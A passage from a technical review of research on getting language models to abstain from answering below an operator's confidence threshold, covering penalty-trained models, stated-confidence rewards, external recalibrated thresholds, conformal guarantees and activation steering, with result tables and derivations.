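Training a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, at only two thresholds raised its score at 0.75, a threshold not used in training, from −5 to +9 points per 100 questions. For this model, training on its own confidence also worked better than training on another model's. Qwen2.5-7B knew more of the answers than OLMo 3, and 29% of its examples at 0.9 contained one, so it had far more to learn from. Both improvements rest on a single training run, and a good score at 0.75 doesn't show that coverage changes correctly between thresholds. Still, they are evidence against the claim that training cannot teach a model to follow a threshold. A model trained at enough thresholds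 seems able to pass the response test, but sensitivity to wording remains unsolved.

The training did little harm to OLMo 3's other behavior. The model didn't abstain more when the prompt stated no threshold, and it was no less accurate when it had to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the model trained at two thresholds declined all 300 questions at requested thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which is sensible for a model that gets about 6% of such questions right.

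### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success after they gave up on a single adjustable model. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, and λ stays fixed throughout each model's training. The table gives results per 100 problems on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty λ | Threshold it implies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
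|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8% |

Each stricter model makes fewer errors and answers fewer problems. The λ = 1 model also tends to abstain on harder problems, since the λ = 0 model was right on only 34% of the problems it declined, against 88% overall. But the table gives little evidence about whether the models can meet a target, because the accuracy of a model that answers everything already exceeds every threshold here except 91%.

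Medical questions are a harder test. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short medical questions with four options, and also tested it on MedQA, whose much longer questions describe patients. With no penalty, the model was right about half the time on both.

| Penalty λ | Threshold it implies | MedMCQA: coverage | MedMCQA: accuracy on answered questions | MedQA: coverage | MedQA: accuracy on answered questions |
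|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 76% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 87% | 6% | 86% |

All three models exceeded their thresholds, even on a type of question that they had not trained on. None of the prompting experiments met its targets as consistently. But the models also gave far fewer right answers. The λ = 5 model gave about 6 per 100 MedMCQA questions, compared with 50 for a model that answers everything. The λ = 10 model declined more than 99% of questions on both sets, probably because it could not find a group of questions on which it would be right 91% of the time. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 likewise produced a model that never answered.

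The reasons the models give for abstaining are a poor guide to what they know. Of 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, 59% cited effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". On one puzzle that the λ = 0 model always solved, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning but gave up one step before the solution.

Each of these models suits one level of risk, so an operator who has only the λ = 5 model has no setting to change, however well the training went. Having all five gives the operator some control, because they can switch between five levels. A threshold of 75% would require another training run, since it corresponds to λ = 3, which isn't one of the five. Training the five medical models took only 138 hours of GPU time in total, but they are tiny, and an operator who rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't retrain it this way.

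Mohamadi and colleagues also chain the models together. The strictest model gets each problem first, and if it abstains, the problem goes to the next strictest. Stopping the chain after two models gives 83 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 MATH problems. Allowing all five gives 90 right and 10 wrong, with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. An operator can change the length of the chain without any further training.

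### Training a stated confidence

Wu and colleagues' second method uses one model for all thresholds by removing the threshold t from the prompt. The model gives an answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1, and a rule outside the model withholds the answer if p is below t. Training therefore only has to make p match the probability that the answer is correct.

They derived the reward by averaging over every threshold that an operator might choose. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so that answering and abstaining break even when the probability of being right equals t. With a stated confidence of p, the rule releases the answer at every threshold below p and withholds it at every threshold above p. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then

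p × (2c − 1) + ∫ from p to 1 of (2t − 1) dt

The integral comes to p − p², so the whole expression simplifies to

reward = 2pc − p²

Now let q be the true probability that the answer is right. Since c is 1 with probability q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when p = q and lowers the reward for any other p, so the best policy is to report the true probability. With q = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for p = 0.7, 0.45 for p = 0.5 and 0.40 for p = 1. The q² term grows with q, so being right more often also raises the expected reward, and the model has no incentive to give bad answers with accurately low confidence.

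Their main measure of success is the SNR gain, where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. They average both numbers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, take the ratio, divide it by the ratio at t = 0 and take the logarithm. This is simpler than it looks. The rule releases an answer with confidence p at a fraction p of the thresholds, so the measure equals

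SNR gain = log(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers)

A gain of zero means that a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Wu and colleagues highlight a gain of 0.806, which means that their model is about 2.2 times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-5. The 0.806 comes from a variant that calculates overall confidence from the model's confidence in separate steps.

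The next table covers SimpleQA and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Training used only mathematics. The "critic" version takes its confidence from a second network that the training algorithm uses to predict rewards.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | BeyondAIME: AUROC | BeyondAIME: SNR gain | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: SNR gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
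| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.07 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 1.20 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The method works well in mathematics. Its AUROC of 0.90 is better than the published figures for factual questions that Yona and colleagues collected, and it reached 0.955 on the easier AIME 2024 problems. The training did not lower accuracy, since the same model trained with ordinary rewards got 36.1% on BeyondAIME. Wu and colleagues count a target t as met when accuracy is above t on answered questions and below t on withheld ones. They report that the first condition held at nearly every threshold and that the second also held. A rule outside the model guarantees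 that coverage never rises as t increases.

The comparison with larger models is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only asked to state their confidence, not trained to do so, and both are well over a year old. The SNR gain also doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are right. If a model halved all of them, its gain would stay the same, but many of its answers would fall below the operator's threshold.

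On SimpleQA, the training improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, so something learned in mathematics carried over to facts. But the model's confidence was far too high. At a threshold of 0.5, 46 of every 100 decisions were mistakes, either releasing a wrong answer or withholding a right one. The model gets only about 6 questions in 100 right, so at least 40 of those mistakes were wrong answers, and at most 11% of the answers it gave can have been right, when an operator using that threshold would have asked for 50%. Wu and colleagues correctly say that the calibration error was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but both errors were very poor, at around 0.45.

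Training a model to state its confidence can also fail outright. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to report the estimated probabilities directly, but in two of three runs the model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers, which made any threshold useless. The same method worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying a threshold of 0.75 to the trained confidence scored about 7 points per 100 questions, nearly as much as training the decision to answer or abstain.

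When a model states its confidence in an answer and a rule rejects that answer, the operator still has the answer and could choose to show it as a guess. The operator can't do this if the model has learned to write "I don't know" instead of an answer.

### Training the decision or training a judge

In theory, if a model's stated confidence is accurate, accepting its answers only above the confidence threshold for a penalty λ should lead to the same decisions as training a model at that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH, using a confidence model trained with a reward much like Wu and colleagues'. The approaches tied when there was no penalty. The fixed-penalty models led by 1.5 points per 100 problems at λ = 1, about 4 at λ = 2 and λ = 5, and 18.6 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the confidence model gave 43 right answers and 2.6 wrong ones per 100 problems, while the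 fixed-penalty model gave 63 and 2.8.

Much of the large gap at λ = 10 comes from inaccurate confidence numbers. If the rule's threshold had been 83% instead of the prescribed 91%, it would have released another 38 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 problems. About 92% of those extra answers were right, so they were worth giving even with a penalty of 10, and the gap would have shrunk to about 12 points. Rescaling the confidence on graded problems would have revealed this. The remaining advantage is considerable and may be worth having for an operator whose penalty is high and never changes.

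Terven and colleagues compared training a model to decide when to answer with training a separate judge of its answers. For the judge, they kept Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged, sampled four answers to each of 2,000 quiz questions and trained a copy of the model to predict whether each answer was right. They then used 500 further questions to rescale the judge's scores, and released an answer only if its score exceeded the threshold. The table compares this method, which they call a selector, with their best reinforcement learning model on the same 200 TriviaQA questions.

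| Threshold | Trained decision: coverage | Trained decision: accuracy on answered questions | Selector: coverage | Selector: accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30% | 73% | 46% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 73% | 34% | 89% |
| 0.85 | 29% | 73% | 19% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 27% | 76% | 10% | 98% |

The model with the trained decision behaves almost the same at every threshold, as if it had been trained for a single risk level of about 0.7. The selector becomes stricter as the threshold rises and meets every target by some margin.

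On the full test set of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector answered 31% of questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. With the untrained model's own P(True), rescaled in the same way, 20% of questions were answered and 23% of those answers were wrong. Training the judge therefore improved selection as well as calibration, raising its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less even, because the selector learned from about four times as many questions, but the three selectors took under 2 hours of computing time, compared with almost 24 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

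The selector, which Terven and colleagues had trained and rescaled only on TriviaQA, did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Averaged over the two thresholds, it scored slightly below a program that never answers, and at the 0.85 threshold only 66% of its answers were right. Strict grading explains some of the poor results. A person reviewed 150 replies from both question sets with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades brought the selector's score on NQ-Open closer to zero but not above it.

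## Applying the threshold outside the model

Terven and colleagues trained a judge for their selector, but the rule for releasing or withholding answers needs no training. An operator can apply the same rule to the answers of an unmodified model, so the model never has to interpret a threshold. The procedure has four steps.

1. Ask the model for its best answer, without mentioning a threshold or abstention.
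2. Obtain a confidence score for that answer.
3. Convert the score into a probability of being right, using questions that someone has already graded.
4. Release the answer if the probability is above t, and otherwise reply "I don't know".

Step 3 is recalibration. In the simplest version that Terven and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B reads its own answer and judges whether it is true. If z is the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False", then

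P(True) = σ(z)

recalibrated probability = σ(az + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logistic regression on 500 graded quiz questions supplies a and b.

Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the rule with raw P(True) answered 71% of the TriviaQA test questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Recalibration reduced the share of questions answered to 20% and the share of wrong answers among them to 23%, which served as the baseline for the trained selector. Recalibration did not improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order and only changes where the threshold falls among them. At 0.65, the recalibrated rule answered 40% of the questions and got 77% of those right, which meets the target. At 0.85, it answered only two of the 2,000 questions, both correctly.

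Coverage cannot rise with t under this procedure. The model produces its answer and score before t is applied, and a probability above 0.9 is also above 0.5, so every answer released at 0.9 is also released at 0.5. The reversals that Moon found in OLMo 3's decisions therefore cannot happen here. An external threshold passes the test of response by construction, but so would a rule that used random numbers as scores, which would answer fewer questions as t rose without becoming more accurate.

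If the score is a perfectly calibrated probability, accuracy on answered questions is an average of probabilities that all exceed t, so it also exceeds t. The number of questions answered then depends on discrimination, which is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Choosing a confidence score

The easiest score to obtain is the percentage a model outputs when prompted for its confidence. An operator can get it from any model, including one accessed over the internet. But models tend to output a few high, round numbers. In Moon's experiments, the SmolLM3 checkpoints gave exactly 75% on between a third and three quarters of the questions. An operator who moved the threshold from just below 75% to just above it would withhold all of those answers at once.

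In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues applied the optimal rule to stated confidence without recalibrating it. The table gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for five of the ten models they tested, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scale adjusts for the size of the penalty, and a program that never answers scores zero.

| Model | Model's own decisions | Rule applied to its stated confidence |
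|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models, but they all stayed below zero. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its confidence rarely cleared a threshold of 91% or more, so the rule withheld nearly all of its answers. Qwen3-Next did badly because its confidence was far too high. Recalibration on graded questions would have lowered that confidence to near the model's actual accuracy, and the rule would then have withheld nearly all of its answers too, for a score of about zero.

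P(True) needs one extra query and access to the probabilities the model gives to individual words, which some commercial providers don't offer. Another kind of score comes from asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known version. It puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups:

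H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the samples in each group. Ten samples with one meaning give H = 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A low value counts as high confidence.

| Score | Extra work for each answer | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | None | 0.60 |
| P(True) | One short query | 0.78 |
| Agreement among samples | Ten samples and a comparison | 0.82 |
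| Semantic entropy | Several samples, grouped by meaning | 0.75 to 0.88 |

The P(True) figure is for Qwen3-14B. The figures for word probability and agreement are averages over several open models and come from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026). The range for semantic entropy covers four small models tested in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). Because the models differ, small gaps in the table mean little. The figures for stated confidence vary even more between models, as Wu and colleagues' SimpleQA results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

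Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of about zero, so no threshold could separate these right answers from the wrong ones. The problem was serious for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target even after they tuned a threshold on graded questions to keep it at 15% or less.

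Error rates on the biomedical questions came much closer to the targets when semantic entropy was combined with a probe, which used the model's activations for the question to predict whether the answer would be right. On the hardest benchmark, of open-ended medical questions, the probe did not reliably improve on semantic entropy. The probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84) and entropy had the higher AUROC for Ministral (0.82 against 0.75), so an operator has to compare the signals on the model it uses.

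### An external threshold against an instruction

Moon compared an external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions and 12 checkpoints. The external threshold used P(True), recalibrated on graded answers to other questions in the same set. Scores are points per 100 questions on the penalty scale.

| Threshold t | Coverage: line | Coverage: rule | Accuracy on answered questions: line | Accuracy on answered questions: rule | Score: line | Score: rule |
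|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +5 | +18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +3 | +5 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −5 | +1 |

At 0.5 the rule beat the line for every checkpoint. It probably did so by answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that P(True) chose better answers than the line at equal coverage. The advantage at 0.75 was within the margin of error, and changing the grades of about two replies per checkpoint could erase it. At 0.9 both methods almost never answered. A perfect selector would have scored +47 at every threshold, and P(True) scored well under half of that even at 0.5.

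These results depend on graded questions that resemble the new ones. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the rule to PopQA, which includes very obscure subjects, the rule allowed answers to 29% of the questions at t = 0.75. It lost 26 points per 100 questions, which implies that only about 52% of those answers were right, while the "I abstain" line gained about 2 points. When recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too strict. It allowed answers to only 11% of the questions at t = 0.75, and close to 89% of those answers were right.

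P(True) ranked the answers in the same order whichever dataset supplied the grades. But a given P(True) score meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA, so the threshold was in the wrong place. Terven and colleagues saw the same thing when they applied their recalibrated P(True) from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. A threshold of 0.65 released answers to 21% of the questions, and 37% of those answers were right.

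### Conformal abstention

Recalibration gives an estimate but no guarantee, even on familiar questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee using conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods whose guarantees hold however bad the model or its confidence score is. If the score is bad, the model answers fewer questions.

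The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable probability that a new question will receive a wrong answer, and collects n graded questions. For each possible threshold on the score, k is the number of those questions to which the system would release a wrong answer. Abstentions count as harmless. The method takes the least strict threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × (k/n) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

which simplifies to

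(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the new question, as if the system had got it wrong. If someone had graded the new question as well, there would be n + 1 graded questions, and the operator could take the least strict threshold at which wrong answers made up no more than a share α of them. If all the questions come from the same source in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most α. The operator can't calculate that threshold without the new question's grade, but counting the new question as wrong gives a threshold at least as strict, and a stricter threshold never adds a wrong answer.

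With n = 999 graded questions and α = 0.05, (k + 1)/1,000 must not exceed 0.05, so the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers. With 19 graded questions, it can let through none. With fewer than 19, even k = 0 fails the condition, so the system has to decline every question.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this on an early Gemini Pro. They scored each answer by drawing ten extra samples and counting how many matched the model's main answer. On puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, with α at 0.1 and 3,200 graded questions, the system answered 8% of the test questions wrong and declined 12%. When the score was the probability of the answer's words instead, the system made about as many errors but declined 22%. With only 15 graded questions, it declined about half of the puzzles on average.

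The 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among its answers can be higher. If the system answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 50 of them wrong, it meets the guarantee even though half of its answers are false. In general, the error rate among answers can be as high as α divided by coverage, which is 8.3% at 60% coverage. Setting α to 0.05 is therefore very different from setting t to 0.95. The company with the drug-information line cares about the callers who get an answer, and conformal abstention does not directly limit the error rate for them.

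The 5% is also an average over the sets of graded questions that the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a true error rate above 5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried versions of the guarantee that hold for at least 95% of such sets. The simplest bound of this kind would allow 11 wrong answers among 999 questions instead of 49, though tighter bounds allow more than 11.

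### Guarantees for the answers given

Controlling the error rate among released answers is harder, because loosening the threshold lowers that rate if the next answer released is right and raises it if that answer is wrong. The proof above relied on a stricter threshold never making things worse, but a stricter threshold can raise this rate.

Some researchers nevertheless used a similar correction in a method called linear expectation constraints, which requires (k + 1)/m ≤ α, where m is the number of graded questions that the system would answer. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with 25 graded questions and a target of 20% in which the true error rate is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it proves that the method has no general guarantee.

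Their replacement first uses one set of graded questions to certify a strict threshold as safe, then uses another set to loosen that threshold by no more steps than the safety margin allows. The method has a large drawback on TriviaQA, as these results for a 20% target show.

| Model | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, corrected method | Error rate among answers, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
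| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 23% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64% | 39% | 10% |

The earlier method's error rates were all close to 20%, so in practice it did roughly what an operator would have asked. The corrected method made only about half the errors it was allowed. On easier multiple-choice questions, it kept 61% to 78% of the answers.

Other methods test candidate thresholds directly, and in 51 of 60 comparisons they released more answers than the corrected method of Wang, Ye and colleagues. Unlike that method's guarantee, theirs holds with high probability for the particular threshold chosen. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) describes one such method, COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds on the error rate. Lin and Dong's own guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only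 as the number of graded questions grows without limit.

No method can escape a limit that depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that the model would get a share μ of all questions wrong if it answered everything, and that the operator wants an error rate of at most α among the answers given. If the system answers a share c of the questions, those answers contain at most αc errors, and the declined questions contain at most 1 − c. So μ ≤ αc + (1 − c), which means that

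share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The open models in Kotte's study got 44% of TriviaQA questions and 80% of NQ-Open questions wrong on average. To keep errors to 10% of the questions they answer, they would have to decline at least 38% and 78% of questions, respectively, even with a perfect confidence score. With real scores, Kotte could certify almost no combination of model and score for question answering at that target. At a 40% target, Kotte could still certify only 13% of the combinations.

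The best method Kotte tested certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on test questions. The 716 combinations also covered tasks such as data extraction. An operator can work out the limit from a graded sample before building anything. If the limit is too high, a more accurate model will help more than a better threshold.

### Guarantees for each topic

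An error rate averaged over all questions can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose that 80% of the calls to the drug-information line concern common drugs and 20% concern rare ones. If 1% of the answers about common drugs and 21% of the answers about rare drugs are wrong, the overall error rate is exactly 5%. A 5% guarantee therefore holds even though callers asking about rare drugs are badly served.

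One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs its own graded questions. At α = 0.05, a topic needs at least 19 before the system may answer anything on it, so 50 topics need at least 950. With only 19, a single released error in a topic's sample would force a stricter threshold for that topic. Calibrating for each user is impractical because hardly any user will supply that many graded questions.

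Researchers have looked for ways to share data between groups, mostly when filtering doubtful claims out of long answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how Cherian and colleagues extended an earlier single-threshold filter so that its guarantee held across subgroups of prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that varies with features of the input, and reports better reliability within subgroups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates by group and combines several models, which let it keep substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods. In all of this work, someone has to specify the groups or features in advance, so a weakness nobody thought of can stay hidden in the average.

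### Labels, queries and feedback

A modest number of labels provides most of the benefit of recalibration. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon's rule lost 89 points per 100 questions with raw P(True) and 4 points after recalibration on 100 graded questions. It gained 2 points with 200 graded questions and 4 with all 2,540. Most companies can grade a few hundred answers, but they have to grade new ones when they change the model or their users begin to ask about something else.

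Extra queries add computation to every answer. P(True) needs only one short query per answer, whereas drawing ten extra samples means generating about eleven answers for each one a user might see, and then comparing them. Phillips and colleagues also tested a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's activations without sampling, but only operators with access to the activations can use it.

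The threshold has few side effects because the model does not change. Its code and creative writing stay the same wherever the operator doesn't apply the threshold, and the operator can still show a withheld answer as a marked guess. A prompt instruction to keep replies short can't switch off the threshold, as it did in Moon's trained model, because the threshold isn't in the prompt. A new prompt could still change the answers and their scores, so the operator should run the graded questions with the same prompt users get. Most of this evidence concerns short answers, and a single score for a page of text would not show which claims to withhold.

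The main weakness is that the threshold may not work on new kinds of questions. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 experiments, aiming for 10% errors among released answers, and 14 missed the target. These were severe tests, since the models would have got at least 40% of the new questions wrong if they had answered all of them. Adjusting the threshold as graded results came in cut the share of missed targets from 60% to 4% under gradual drift, but 14 of the 16 transfers between datasets still missed the target.

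A stricter monitor, which released answers only while it could certify their error rate, met the target in all 16. On easier data it still released 65% to 97% of the answers. The monitor needs grades for withheld answers as well as released ones, and Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the error rate under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it releases. User complaints cover only released answers, so an operator who wants the guarantee also needs someone to grade the withheld ones.

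## Changing the model's internal confidence signals

Activation steering changes a model's computation as it runs, whereas an external threshold only filters the model's answers. An engineer multiplies a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at one point in the computation. If the vector governs abstention, an operator could control abstention by adjusting that strength.

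Kumaran and colleagues tried steering a model's internal confidence signals as part of their experiments on multiple-choice questions, where abstaining was a fifth option. They used Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to a model's activations, which they did not have for GPT-4o.

### Building a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers and hands it on to the next. The researchers recorded this list at the end of the prompt, just before Gemma answered. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and for each they calculated

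margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

They took the 75 questions with the largest margins and the 75 with the smallest, and picked 25 from each group so that the options 1 to 4 came up about equally often. Otherwise the vector might have encoded a preference for a particular digit. Gemma's average confidence in its answer was 64% in the first group and 29% in the second. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups:

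vector = average activations on the 25 high-confidence questions − average activations on the 25 low-confidence questions

The subtraction cancels whatever the groups have in common, such as the prompt format. The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of each layer's activation size, multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and added it at one layer at a time on 500 new questions. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it should make Gemma less confident.

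### More answers of the same quality

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Between these extremes, abstention fell steadily as the steering moved from low to high confidence. The steered figures are averages over layers 30 to 40, around the middle of the stack, and the effect peaked at layer 31. Even the strongest steering was only 6% of the size of the activations, so Gemma's abstention rate is evidently easy to change.

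Accuracy on answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% at the cautious end to 53.7% at the confident end. The table converts these figures to results per 100 questions. The last row shows what would happen if enough of the confident end's answers were withheld at random to match the cautious end's coverage.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
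|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push to low confidence | 20 | 14 | 66.5 | 59% | +6 | −21 |
| Strongest push to high confidence | 50 | 43 | 7 | 54% | +7 | −79 |
| High confidence, then random withholding | 18 | 16 | 66.5 | 54% | +2 | −29 |

Moving the setting from its most cautious to its most confident adds about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones, so the two extremes are worth nearly the same to an operator with a threshold of 0.5. An operator with a threshold of 0.75 would do better with a program that never answers, and even the most cautious setting leaves accuracy 16 points short of the target.

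Steering cut Gemma's wrong answers by two thirds, from 43 to 14, and almost all of that reduction came from answering less. Of the 59.5 additional answers that the cautious setting withholds, about 49% would have been wrong, compared with 46% if it had withheld answers at random. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to choose which answers to withhold from the ability to answer better.

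Steering probably selected so poorly for two reasons. First, both groups of 25 contained only correct answers, so the vector was not designed to capture the difference between right and wrong. Second, steering applies the same push to every question. If a model abstains whenever some internal signal is below a cut-off, adding a constant to the signal has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. The model answers more questions, but the signal still ranks them in the same order.

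Even so, an external threshold on Gemma's own confidence could have given somewhat better accuracy. Its rescaled answer probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.62. If the scores for right answers and for wrong answers each follow a bell curve, a threshold with the same coverage of 33.5% would give an accuracy of roughly 66%. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that steering lost some of the little information in those scores.

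### Confidence, or a preference for abstaining?

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether steering changes abstention by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among its possible routes. About 67% of the effect went through confidence and 26% through the decision rule. The share through confidence rose to 71% when they controlled for question difficulty, so differences in difficulty do not explain the pattern. They conclude that confidence causes abstention.

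The 67% is less informative than it looks. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of "5", the reply that means abstaining. Gemma always gives its most probable reply, so a shift of probability from "5" to the other digits is almost the same as abstaining less often, and a close link between the two is to be expected.

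The vector is similarly ambiguous. The two groups differed in confidence, but also in their average probability of abstaining, which was 12% in one and 27% in the other. A vector that encoded only a preference for choosing "5" could therefore have produced much the same results. The experiment still shows that something in the middle layers strongly affects abstention, which is enough for an operator who wants to change how often the model answers.

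### Predicting correctness from the activations

Better steering would need a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues searched for one using linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. They applied the probes to activations at the position where they had steered, just before Gemma answered.

The probes explained 58% of the variation in Gemma's rescaled answer probabilities and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated when asked. But their AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.59 at the best layer, slightly below that of the rescaled probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention no better than chance.

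At this point in the computation, a linear probe recovers a lot of information about Gemma's confidence but little about whether its answer is right. A more complex probe, or one that reads the activations after the answer, might recover more. The questions Gemma got right were also hard to separate from those it got wrong, because another model had written a plausible wrong option for each question.

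The same activations predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers removed everything that the two confidence measures could predict. Question difficulty, subject and the spread of probability over the four options explained hardly any of this remaining predictive power. Gemma's decisions to abstain evidently depend on something besides its measured confidence. That factor is still unidentified, and there is no sign that it makes the decisions more accurate.

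### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied which names a model recognises. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

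Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-name feature responded to the film title *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-name feature responded to the invented title *20 Angry Men*. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

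These interventions were about twice the size of the activations themselves, far stronger than Kumaran and colleagues' steering. Besides affecting the decision to answer, amplifying the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. A model steered this way may decline partly because steering has interfered with its recall, so stronger steering could suppress what the model knows along with its errors.

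In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku said it could find no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, Haiku named a sport seemingly at random. Suppressing the same features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes made it respond as if unsure.

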